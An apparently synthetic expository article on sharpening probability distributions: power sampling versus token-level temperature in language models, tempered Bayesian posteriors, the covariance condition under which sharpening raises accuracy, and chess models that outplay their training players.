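# When sharpening a pretrained distribution recovers its best behavior and when it amplifies its flaws

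## What it means to raise a distribution to a power

A probabilistic model gives each possible outcome a probability between 0 and 1, and the probabilities add up to 1. Sharpening this distribution shifts probability from unlikely outcomes to likely ones. This is usually done by raising every probability to the same power, greater than 1, and then dividing each result by the new total so that they add up to 1 again. Lowering the "temperature" setting of a language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) applies a version of this method.

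Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the method to the statistician D. R. Cox, who used it in 1958 to check forecasts of yes-or-no events. Cox looked for the power that made a set of forecasts fit the outcomes best. If that power was above one, the forecasts had the right general pattern but varied too little, and if it was below one, they were too extreme.

Sharpening adds no information to the probabilities the model already assigns, so a correct answer and a common mistake that start out equally probable stay equally probable. Whether sharpening helps therefore depends on whether the model assigns higher probability to better answers.

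People also sharpen both distributions over outputs, such as texts, translations or chess moves, and distributions over a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. The two are easy to confuse because the formula is nearly the same, but their effects can differ greatly. Raising an output distribution to the fifth power can turn a 75% prediction into near-certainty, while doing the same to a parameter distribution may barely change the prediction.

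### Exponent, temperature, mode, entropy

Write p(y) for the probability of an output y. With exponent α, the sharpened probability is

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Z, where Z is the sum of p(y′)^α over all outputs y′.

If three outputs have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, raising each to the power α = 2 gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. These total 0.38, and dividing each by 0.38 gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Setting α = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and an α between 0 and 1 flattens it.

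| Exponent α | Temperature T | First output | Second output | Third output | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 |

Sharpening raises the ratio between two outputs' probabilities to the power α (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026, *Sharpen Without Search*). If one output starts out 1.67 times as probable as another, it becomes 2.8 times as probable at α = 2 and 7.7 times as probable at α = 4. Small differences grow into large ones, but outputs that start out equally probable stay that way at every exponent.

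Temperature is one divided by the exponent, T = 1/α, so a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution. The term comes from statistical physics, where the Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of each state of a physical system. A hot system visits its states almost evenly, while a cold one stays near its lowest-energy states. A neural network computes a raw score for each candidate, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Dividing the scores by T before exponentiating has the same effect as raising the final probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling again.

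The mode is the most probable single output. Sharpening doesn't change how outputs rank by probability, so the mode stays the same. As α grows without limit, all the probability moves onto the mode, or is split equally if several outputs tie. As α shrinks toward zero, the outputs become equally likely.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The common version, Shannon entropy, is the average of −log p(y) over outputs drawn from the distribution. It is zero when one output has all the probability and largest when all outputs are equally likely, which for three outputs means 1.58 bits. Mattei and Loureiro give a short proof that entropy can only fall or stay the same as the exponent α rises, because its rate of decrease equals α times the variance of the log-probabilities under the sharpened distribution. They also restate an older result that, if the original distribution has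 a single mode, raising it to a power gives theKL-closest distribution with a given entropy, where KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is a standard measure of distance. Sharpening is therefore the smallest change, by that measure, for someone who wants a more certain model and has no other information.

### A language model as a distribution over whole texts

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program draws one of them, appends it to the text and repeats, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a complete text is the product of these steps:

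p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

where the bar means "given". The logarithm of this product is the text's log-likelihood. So a model that only ever predicts one token at a time nevertheless defines a distribution over all complete texts, and it makes sense to raise that distribution to a power. The result, with each text's probability proportional to p(y)^α, is the power distribution.

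The power distribution favors texts that are individually probable, so a large group of improbable texts loses share even if its combined probability is high. Suppose that one answer to a question has probability 0.2 and that 80 other answers have probability 0.01 each. Ordinary sampling returns the leading answer only one time in five, although it is twenty times as probable as any other. At α = 2 its share rises to 83%, and at α = 4 to more than 99.9%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues start from the case where the leading answer is correct and the errors are scattered, but the arithmetic is the same when the leading answer is wrong.

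The total Z is the sum of the powered probabilities of every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens, which is too many to add up, so all methods for sampling from a real model's power distribution are approximate.

### Why sharpening each token gives something else

Decoding software instead uses a method that takes little compute. At each step, it raises the next-token probabilities to the power α, rescales them and draws a token. This is token-level temperature, the "low temperature" setting in chatbots and programming interfaces. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) prove that the resulting distribution differs from the one obtained by raising the probabilities of whole sequences to the power α. They call the belief that the two are the same a common misconception.

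As an example, suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every text is two tokens long. The text ab has probability 0.44, ba and bb have 0.28 each, and aa has zero. The first token is then a with probability 0.44 and b with probability 0.56.

The power distribution with α = 2 squares the probability of each full text, so ab has weight 0.44² = 0.194, while ba and bb have 0.28² = 0.078 each. The texts that begin with a therefore hold 0.194 out of a total of 0.350, or 55%. For the first token, token-level temperature adds up the probabilities of the texts that begin with each token and then squares the sums. The weights are 0.44² = 0.194 for a and 0.56² = 0.314 for b, so a gets 38%.

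| Exponent α | First token a, power distribution | First token a, token-level temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| no limit | 1 | 0 |

Here the two methods move in opposite directions as the exponent rises. In the limit, the power distribution returns the mode, ab. Token-level temperature becomes greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and produces ba or bb, either of which is much less probable than ab. A temperature of zero therefore does not guarantee the model's most probable text. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) illustrates this with a more realistic example. A language model that has to name an action gives "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" a probability of 0.3 each, and irrelevant replies the remaining 0.1. Two of the actions start with "tap", so that token has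 probability 0.6, against 0.3 for "close". A low enough token-level temperature removes "close door" as well as the irrelevant replies, although "close door" was as probable as each of the other two actions. Sharpening whole texts removes only the irrelevant replies and leaves each action with a probability of one third.

The discrepancy arises because token-level temperature rescales probabilities at every step, while the power distribution rescales them once, over complete texts. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the two agree if and only if the product of the totals used to divide each step's probabilities is the same for every text. This condition holds if earlier tokens have no influence on later ones, as in a series of coin tosses, but not for anything resembling language. In the small example, the product is 0.51 for ab and 0.25 for ba.

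### The role of the continuations

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) gives a general formula for the difference between the two methods, covering any two candidate tokens at any point in a text. Let p(a) be the model's probability for a as the next token, and let q_a(z) be the probability of each continuation z after a. Under the power distribution, the weight of a is the sum of (p(a) × q_a(z))^α over all continuations, which equals p(a)^α multiplied by the sum of q_a(z)^α. Token-level temperature uses only p(a)^α, so the sum of q_a(z)^α accounts for the entire difference.

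The sum has a standard interpretation through Rényi entropy, a family of measures of spread with an order α:

H_α(q) = log(Σ q(z)^α) / (1 − α).

As α approaches 1, it becomes the Shannon entropy. At α = 2 the sum inside the logarithm is the probability that two independent draws from q come out identical, so a low value means that the draws tend to repeat. In these terms the formula is

(odds of a against b under the power distribution) / (odds of a against b under token-level temperature) = exp((1 − α)(H_α(q_a) − H_α(q_b))).

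In the example, token a has only one continuation, so its Rényi entropy is zero. Token b has two equally likely continuations, so its Rényi entropy is log 2. At α = 2 the right-hand side is exp(log 2) = 2, which matches a direct calculation in which the odds of a against b are 1.23 under the power distribution and 0.62 under token-level temperature. So for α above one, the power distribution gives more weight than ordinary low-temperature decoding to tokens that lead to a few highly probable continuations, and less weight to tokens whose continuations are more scattered.

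Tomihari and Sato computed both sides for an artificial model with 64 possible next tokens, whose frequencies fell off roughly as word frequencies do, and 256 possible continuations of each. The two sides agreed for every pair of tokens at six exponents from 1.1 to 8, as they must if the proof is right. Sometimes one token was more probable under token-level temperature and the other was more probable under the power distribution. Every continuation in this model had nonzero probability, so such reversals can occur without an impossible text like the aa above.

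In long texts the correction can become enormous, because the entropy of a continuation adds up over its tokens. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) emphasizes this in arguing against the common practice of averaging entropy per token. If two candidate tokens are each followed by 100 mutually independent tokens, and the Rényi entropies of the two continuations differ by only 0.1 per token (in natural-log units), then at α = 4 the formula gives a factor of exp(3 × 10), or about ten trillion. When no tokens remain, the factor is 1, so the two methods agree on the last token of a text, as *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) notes.

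High entropy in the continuations sometimes means the model is uncertain about the answer, but it can also mean there are many good ways to word what comes after a token. The formula does not distinguish between a hundred different answers and a hundred phrasings of one answer.

Lowering the token-level temperature also doesn't guarantee less varied text. Raising the exponent α on a single distribution always lowers its entropy, and the same holds for the power distribution over texts, but sharpening token by token can raise the entropy of the whole text. Mattei and Loureiro show this with a two-token model in which the first token is nearly a coin toss (0.51 against 0.49). The slightly likelier first token leads to another near coin toss, and the other leads to an almost certain second token. As α rises, probability gradually shifts toward the first token with the uncertain continuation.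 The entropy of the whole text is 1.55 bits at α = 1, falls to 1.52 at α = 2 and returns to 1.55 by α = 10, before it finally declines. They leave open how much this matters in real language models.

### Sharpening a belief about parameters

In all of the above, the model stays fixed and only its outputs change. An exponent can also be used in Bayesian statistics, which treats a model's parameters as unknown and describes what is known about them with a probability distribution. The prior is that distribution before seeing any data. The likelihood is the probability that each parameter setting gives to the observed data. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, which is the distribution after seeing the data. To make a prediction, one averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior.

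Generalized Bayes puts an exponent η on the likelihood:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

Statisticians call η the learning rate, but it is unrelated to the step size of the same name in neural-network training. Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule. *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions* (2021) explains that a large η concentrates the posterior around the parameters that fit the data best, while a small one gives the prior more weight. Much of the interest in η comes from misspecification, where no parameter setting matches the process that produced the data. The usual remedy is a value below one.

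A coin makes the effect concrete. Its one parameter is θ, the chance of heads. Start with a uniform prior, under which every θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, and toss the coin ten times. Eight heads and two tails give a likelihood of θ⁸(1 − θ)². The average of θ under the posterior is 9/12, so the predicted chance of heads on the next toss is 0.75. With an exponent η the prediction becomes

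(1 + 8η) / (2 + 10η).

An exponent of η = 5 gives a posterior mean of 0.79, and η = 0.5 gives 0.71. The exponent multiplies the data, so at η = 5 the ten tosses count as fifty, forty of them heads. The posterior therefore narrows, and its standard deviation drops from 0.12 at η = 1 to 0.06.

Sharpening the prediction itself, by raising 0.75 and 0.25 to the fifth power and rescaling, gives heads a probability of 0.996. As the exponent grows, this probability approaches 1, while the prediction from the sharpened posterior approaches 0.8. The limits differ because sharpening the posterior removes uncertainty about θ, the coin's probability of heads, but not the randomness of the toss. Even if we were certain that θ is 0.8, we would still expect the coin to land tails one time in five.

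In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) describe how the prediction approaches the one from the single best-fitting parameter value as the exponent grows. They call this limit the plug-in prediction. It is certain only if the best-fitting value makes one outcome certain. After three tosses that all come up tails, the best-fitting θ is zero, so the plug-in prediction gives heads a probability of zero. Bayes' rule with a uniform prior gives heads 0.20, and an exponent of 5 lowers that to 0.06. A fair coin produces three straight tails one time in eight, so strongly sharpening the posterior can make predictions much worse when data are scarce.

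With more data, the choice of exponent soon makes almost no difference to predictions. After 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, the predicted chance of heads lies between 0.798 and 0.800 for every exponent from 0.5 to 5. McLatchie and colleagues prove more generally that, for exponents within any fixed range, predictions converge to the plug-in prediction as the sample grows, whether or not the model is misspecified. Their proof requires the posterior to concentrate around the best parameter value as data accumulate. They point out that Bayesian neural networks never meet the assumptions, so the theorem does not contradict the finding that cold posteriors, which are sharper than Bayes' rule prescribes, sometimes predict better in those networks.

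Strictly speaking, a cold posterior raises the whole posterior to a power, including the prior, not just the likelihood. This makes no difference for the coin, because a uniform prior raised to any power is still uniform. For the bell-shaped priors centered on zero that are common for neural networks, raising the prior to a power η divides its variance by η. Changing the width of the prior therefore turns either version into the other, as *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) describes.

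A statistician can sharpen both the posterior and the predictions. McLatchie and colleagues discuss such a "twice-tempered" prediction, which Wu and Martin proposed in 2021 to address a practical failing of the exponent on the likelihood. If the model is misspecified, even its best parameter setting gives probabilities that do not match how often things happen, and the exponent cannot correct them because it changes only the confidence in that setting.

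## The condition under which sharpening improves outputs

Suppose a model can answer a question in 41 ways. Two outputs are correct, and each has probability 0.20. One wrong output has probability 0.22, and 38 other wrong outputs have probability 0.01 each. Ordinary sampling returns a correct output 40% of the time. Sharpening to α = 2 raises that rate to 61%, but the rate falls to 58% at α = 4, 48% at α = 8 and 30% at α = 16. The rate approaches zero as α grows further.

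Mild sharpening helps here because it suppresses the 38 scattered errors, but strong sharpening hurts because it magnifies the most probable error's narrow lead over each correct output. Both effects follow from one rule. At any exponent α, expected quality changes with α at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and log-likelihood, computed over outputs drawn from the distribution sharpened to that exponent. Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, so it is positive here if outputs with above-average log-likelihood also tend to have above-average quality.

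Tomihari and Sato prove the rule for any numerical measure of quality. In *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) work out its consequences for tasks with right and wrong answers.

### Deriving the rule

Write ℓ(y) for the log-likelihood of an output, using natural logarithms, and r(y) for its quality. Taking the logarithm of the sharpened probability gives

log p_α(y) = α ℓ(y) − log Z(α).

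As α rises, the first term changes at the rate ℓ(y). For the second, Z(α) is the sum of p(y)^α over all outputs, and the derivative of each p(y)^α is ℓ(y) p(y)^α. Dividing the sum of these derivatives by Z(α) gives the average log-likelihood under the sharpened distribution, L(α). Therefore

d log p_α(y) / dα = ℓ(y) − L(α).

An output gains probability exactly when its log-likelihood exceeds the current average. In the example, each correct output has a log-likelihood of −1.61, the leading error has −1.51 and each of the other errors has −4.61. At α = 1 the average is −2.73, so the correct outputs and the leading error gain probability while the other 38 outputs lose it. By α = 4 those 38 have almost no probability left and the average has risen to −1.57, so the correct outputs are now below average and lose probability.

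Expected quality is R(α), the sum of p_α(y) r(y) over all outputs. Each p_α(y) changes at the rate p_α(y) (ℓ(y) − L(α)), so

dR/dα = Σ p_α(y) r(y) (ℓ(y) − L(α)) = Cov(r, ℓ).

The sum is a covariance because the deviations ℓ(y) − L(α) average to zero, so subtracting the mean quality from every r(y) leaves the total unchanged.

The rule holds for every exponent above zero. If the covariance is negative at α = 1, slightly flattening the distribution would improve the outputs. The total gain from sharpening is the integral of the covariance from 1 to the chosen exponent, so a positive covariance in the original model guarantees an improvement only for a small enough step. If quality is an increasing linear function of log-likelihood, the covariance is a positive multiple of the variance of log-likelihood, so sharpening can never lower expected quality.

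Tomihari and Sato illustrate the rule with artificial quality scores for a language model's answers to competition mathematics problems. They made each score by mixing a pseudo-random number with the answer's log-likelihood in varying proportions, some of them negative. The gain from power sampling grew roughly linearly with the covariance between score and log-likelihood. This result was nearly guaranteed because the scores were built partly from log-likelihood. It confirms that the arithmetic works in practice, but does not show whether actual correctness correlates with log-likelihood.

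### Right-or-wrong tasks

Let r(y) be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Expected quality is then P, the probability of a correct output. Let δ be the mean log-likelihood of correct outputs minus that of wrong outputs, both under the current sharpened distribution. The overall mean L is a mixture of the two group means with weights P and 1 − P, so the correct group's mean exceeds L by (1 − P)δ. Multiplying by the group's probability gives

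dP/dα = P(1 − P)δ.

The sign of δ sets the direction of change. The factor P(1 − P) is largest when correct and wrong outputs are equally common, and close to zero when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

| Exponent α | Probability correct, P | Gap δ | Rate of change of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.862 | 0.447 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.130 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.58 | −0.095 | −0.023 |
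| 8 | 0.48 | −0.095 | −0.024 |
| 16 | 0.30 | −0.095 | −0.020 |

The gap reaches zero at about α = 2.3, where P peaks just below 0.61.

Tomihari and Sato also tried power sampling on a model with random, untrained parameters. The average log-likelihood per token rose from −13.4 to −12.4, while accuracy stayed at zero. They use this as a control for the case where likelihood and correctness are unrelated. The control is weak because P(1 − P) is zero when no output is correct, so accuracy could not have changed for any value of δ.

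Why does the gap change sign in the example? Xiao and colleagues show that

dδ/dα = (variance of log-likelihood among correct outputs) − (variance among wrong outputs).

This follows from applying the covariance rule inside each group with log-likelihood as the quality. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so as α increases, each group's mean log-likelihood rises at a rate equal to the variance of log-likelihood within the group. The mean rises quickly in a group with a wide spread because sharpening shifts probability from the group's less likely outputs to its more likely ones. In the example, the two correct outputs are equally probable, so their variance is zero. The variance among the wrong outputs is 2.22 at α = 1. Their mean log-likelihood there is −3.47, far below that of the correct outputs, but only because the 38 improbable errors pull it down. By α = 2 it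 has risen to −1.74.

As α grows without limit, only the most probable output in each group matters. The gap tends to the log-likelihood of the most probable correct output minus that of the most probable wrong one, which here is log(0.20/0.22), or −0.095. The number of correct outputs does not affect this limit. The two correct outputs together are almost twice as probable as the leading error, but each is less probable than that error, so P tends to zero. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar warning about attention, the mechanism that weights the items of a language model's input: setting the temperature to zero lowers accuracy if the wrong item has the highest score.

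Xiao and colleagues distinguish four cases by the sign of δ at α = 1 and its sign in the limit. The table gives an invented example of each, and the original example is in the second row.

| Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | δ at α = 1 | δ in the limit | P at α = 1 | P at α = 2 | P at α = 4 | P in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at 0.20 | 1 at 0.18, 42 at 0.01 | 2.13 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 1 |
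| 2 at 0.20 | 1 at 0.22, 38 at 0.01 | 1.86 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1 at 0.30, 30 at 0.01 | 2 at 0.20 | −1.30 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 60 at 0.01 | 1 at 0.40 | −3.69 | −3.69 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0 |

The first two rows differ only in how the wrong outputs share their total of 0.60. Moving 0.04 from the leading error to the scattered ones changes the limit from always wrong to always right. In the third row, someone who tried only α = 2 would conclude that sharpening hurts. In the fourth, the model is right more often than wrong, but its correct answers are spread over 60 outputs, as could happen if there were many ways to write a valid solution and one standard mistake. Doubling the exponent nearly eliminates those correct answers. Because δ can change sign more than once, its signs at the two ends don't determine its sign in between.

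The best exponent also differs across actual questions. Xiao and colleagues tested exponents from 1 to 16 on 20 problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics. Of the five problems they plot, one reached its highest accuracy only at α = 16, another was already at 100% at α = 2, and the other three did best at an intermediate exponent. These differences led them to choose the exponent separately for each question. Their sampler only approximates the power distribution, so the curves need not follow the formula exactly.

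### The loss of variety

Sharpening reduces variety whether or not it improves quality. The covariance rule gives a short derivation of the identity that Mattei and Loureiro proved, starting from the entropy of the sharpened distribution:

H(α) = −Σ p_α(y) log p_α(y) = log Z(α) − α L(α).

The derivative of log Z(α) is L(α), as in the first derivation. The derivative of L(α) is the variance of log-likelihood, by the covariance rule with log-likelihood as the quality. Differentiating both terms gives

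dH/dα = L(α) − L(α) − α Var(ℓ) = −α Var(ℓ).

This formula has no term for quality. In the 41-output example, entropy falls from 3.93 bits at α = 1 to 1.87 at α = 2, 1.56 at α = 4 and 1.19 at α = 16, while accuracy rises up to α = 2 and then drops. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) describes sharpening as a tradeoff between expected log-likelihood and entropy. The power distribution maximizes expected log-likelihood plus 1/α times entropy, so a larger α gives entropy less weight. This also links the power distribution to training a model with its own log-likelihood as the reward.

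Losing entropy is harmless, even desirable, when the lost outputs are errors, but it reduces variety without improving quality when they are as good as the ones that remain. Suppose a model has two equally good outputs, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. Quality is constant, so its covariance with log-likelihood is zero, and sharpening cannot change the expected quality. But sharpening does change the probabilities, to 0.69 and 0.31 at α = 4 and to 0.96 and 0.04 at α = 16, so a slight preference for one wording becomes an almost fixed choice. With more alternatives, the same process can lead to mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few forms although other acceptable ones exist.

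The size of the effect differs between questions even when the exponent is the same, because the gaps in log-likelihood between outputs are much wider on some questions than on others. At α = 4, sharpening multiplies the odds between two outputs by about 20 if their log-likelihoods differ by 1, and by about 3.3 million if they differ by 5. For exponents close to one, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, show that the KL divergence between the sharpened distribution and the original is approximately

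(α − 1)² / 2 × Var(ℓ).

The same exponent can therefore change the distribution slightly on one question, where outputs have similar likelihoods, and nearly collapse it on another, where likelihoods vary widely.

Sharpening can reduce variety without reducing the chance that at least one of several attempts at a question succeeds. If each of k independent samples is correct with probability P, that chance is 1 − (1 − P)^k, which rises whenever P does, however much entropy has fallen. But across many questions, pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, can fall even as average single-sample accuracy rises. Suppose sharpening raises P from 0.4 to 0.9 on one question and lowers it from 0.2 to 0 on another. Average accuracy with one sample rises from 0.30 to 0.45, but the average chance of at least one correct answer in eight samples falls from 0.91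 to 0.50, because extra attempts add little on the first question and cannot help on the second.

### What the condition leaves open

The covariance rule describes what happens for a given model and task but does not explain why likely outputs should be good. It is also hard to use in advance, because measuring δ requires knowing which outputs are correct.

The rule compares different outputs for the same question. A model might have high log-likelihoods on easy questions and low ones on hard questions, so that its likelihoods predict very well which questions it will get right. Sharpening would still not improve its outputs if, within each question, correct and wrong outputs had the same average log-likelihood. Evidence that likelihoods predict accuracy across questions therefore can't replace evidence about δ.

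A model learns its probabilities from text, and they reflect how typical an output is as well as whether it is right, so a common misconception can have a high probability. Probability also depends on length, because each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than one. Suppose a model stops immediately, giving a blank answer, once in a thousand attempts. Otherwise it writes a 300-token solution, choosing each token with probability 0.9, so each individual solution has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The blank answer is by far the most probable single text. At α = 2 its weight is 10⁻⁶, while all the solutions together have a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The model would therefore return a blank answer almost every time, even if all its solutions were correct.

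In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) trained language models to match the power distribution at α = 4, which approximated it more closely than existing samplers do. One base model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed into overly short outputs. Its instruction-tuned version did not, and its accuracy on MATH500 rose to 78.4%, from 75.4% with ordinary low-temperature decoding. They suggest that instruction tuning had taught the model more about how long an answer should be. For Phi-3.5-mini, a weaker instruction-tuned model, MATH500 accuracy rose from 41.7% to 43.6%, and accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions did not improve.

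Talwar and colleagues conclude that faithful sharpening helps only if the model is already reasonably well aligned with the task. Their results fit that conclusion, but they infer alignment from accuracy instead of measuring the gap in log-likelihood between correct and wrong outputs. Accuracy alone does not determine that gap. For example, the model in the last row of the four-case table is right 60% of the time before sharpening but 4% of the time at α = 2.

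## Chess models that outplay the players they learned from

Chess is the clearest case of sharpening that works. Weak players often find the good move, and when they miss it, they tend to make different mistakes. A model that imitates many of them can therefore give the good move the highest probability even in positions where most of them miss it. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained such models on the games of weak players and lowered the temperature. The models then played up to several hundred rating points stronger than any player in the data. The paper calls this transcendence, defined as earning a higher average reward than the best single expert who contributed to the training data.

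### How an average turns into a vote

A model trained to predict the next move learns the average of the players' move probabilities in each position, so a move that 40% of them would play gets a probability of about 0.40. At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always plays the most popular move. In effect, each player has one vote, and an inconsistent player splits it among several moves. Zhang and Malach (2024), in an article also titled *Transcendence*, compare such a model to a beginner who plays whichever suggestion is loudest in an auditorium full of 1000-rated players.

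Suppose 40% of players find the only good move in each of two positions. In the first, the other 60% split evenly among six different blunders. In the second, they all make the same blunder, such as taking a pawn and losing the queen.

| Exponent α | Good move, scattered blunders | Good move, shared blunder | The shared blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
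| 4 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 8 | above 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The same share of players make a mistake in both positions. In the first, the good move is more likely than any single mistake, so the covariance between quality and log-likelihood is positive. In the second, the only mistake is more likely than the good move, so the covariance is negative.

The most likely move in the pooled distribution can also be better than every individual player's most likely move. Suppose one player chooses a bad move on the left of the board with probability 0.55 and a good central move with probability 0.45, while another chooses a bad move on the right with probability 0.55 and the same central move with probability 0.45. Sharpening either player's distribution alone favors a bad move. Their average gives the central move 0.45 and each bad move 0.275, so sharpening the average favors the good move.

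Real players make both kinds of mistake. Maia is a family of neural networks that predict human moves at particular rating levels. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues) shows a position in which the networks predict a tempting but wrong pawn move, b6, for players rated up to about 1500. Even for terrible blunders, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. Other errors come from circumstances such as time pressure. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports that human move quality drops sharply as the clock runs down, and that a model without access to the clock plays too well at those moments, as one would expect if it blends hurried moves with considered ones.

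### What must hold for the vote to beat the best player

Zhang and colleagues prove their results for an idealized learner. There are k experts, all facing the same distribution of positions, and a randomly chosen expert supplies the move in each. The learner has unlimited data and can represent any function, so it reproduces the average of the experts' move distributions exactly. Write R(f) for the average reward of a way of playing f. Because reward is linear in the move probabilities, the unsharpened model f̄ earns

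R(f̄) = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)) / k,

which cannot exceed the reward of the best expert. Under these assumptions, then, imitation alone never produces transcendence.

The player f_max always chooses the most probable move under f̄ and splits ties evenly. By the main theorem, the model earns more than the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if and only if f_max also earns more than the best expert. The proof shows that as the temperature approaches zero, the model's choice in each position approaches that of f_max, and so does its average reward. The paper's formula divides the probabilities by the temperature, whereas ordinary decoding divides their logarithms. The two differ at intermediate temperatures but have the same limit.

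If every move is either good or bad, the condition holds when the most popular move is good in a larger share of positions than the best player gets right. Suppose the best player finds the good move 55% of the time. If three quarters of positions are of the scattered kind in the table and one quarter are of the shared kind, the most popular move is good 75% of the time, which beats the best player, but with equal numbers of each it is good only 50% of the time, which does not. Moderate sharpening would still beat the best player in the second case, since the model finds the good move 57% of the time at α = 4. The theorem does not cover such cases because it requires success at every sufficiently low temperature.

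Two other results give conditions under which the vote is sure to outplay the experts. In the first, a single expert plays perfectly except for occasional moves chosen uniformly at random. In the second, each expert plays perfectly in one group of positions and randomly in the rest, and the test includes positions from at least two groups. Suppose, in the second case, that there are ten experts and 30 legal moves, only one of which is good. The good move has an average probability of 0.13, and every other move has 0.03. At α = 4, the model plays the good move 92% of the time, although only one expert in ten knows it. Both results assume that errors are random and favor no particular wrong move, so they don't cover blunders that the experts share.

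A literal vote also requires many players to have faced the same position. After about move 15, nearly every game is new, so the model has to infer what the players would have done from similar positions. Zhang and colleagues found that positions with similar winning chances lie close together in the model's internal representation. This makes the inference plausible but does not show that it is accurate.

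### Training on games below a rating ceiling

Zhang and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on games that people played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess server. Each model had about 50 million parameters. One, ChessFormer 1000, learned only from games between players rated at most 1000, and two others had rating limits of 1300 and 1500. The models received the moves and results as plain text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

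Each model then played 100 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at each of three reduced levels. The team had earlier estimated the Lichess ratings of those levels at about 1552, 1842 and 2142 by matching them against Maia bots on Lichess. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

The team tested temperatures from 0.001, where play is almost deterministic, to 1.5. ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 exceeded their ceilings only at low temperatures, and both reached about 1500 at 0.001, though a later passage gives a rating nearer 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its ceiling at any temperature. The rating comparison relies on two sets of bots, each with some error, but the calibration uncertainty of 45 to 59 points is small compared with ChessFormer 1000's margin of 450 or more.

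The theorem assumes a vote over whole moves, but the models write each move character by character. The ratings therefore reflect token-level temperature, which only approximates such a vote. For example, if a rook move is the most popular but two knight moves have a higher combined probability, greedy decoding can miss the rook move because both knight moves start with N.

### Where the gain arises

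To find out which moves improved, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. For each move the model made, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each alternative.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top three | Among its top five |
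|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The average gain from the lowest temperature is 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain exceeds 5 points in some positions, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that large improvements in a few positions account for the higher rating. In one of their examples, Black's rook shields the queen from attack, and only one rook move avoids a heavy loss. As the temperature falls, the model's probability shifts to that move. Such positions fit their explanation because a single mistake can decide the game. But 5 points is only a little over twice the average, and smaller gains could also add up over a game of about 38 moves.

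### Why the 1500 model did not improve on its players

Zhang and colleagues attribute ChessFormer 1500's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same relation doesn't hold between 1500- and 2000-rated players. To test their explanation, they sampled a million games from each dataset, selected positions with more than 100 recorded moves, and computed the entropy of the players' choices relative to the number of legal moves. As they had predicted, average entropy was highest in the 1000 dataset and lowest in the 1500 dataset.

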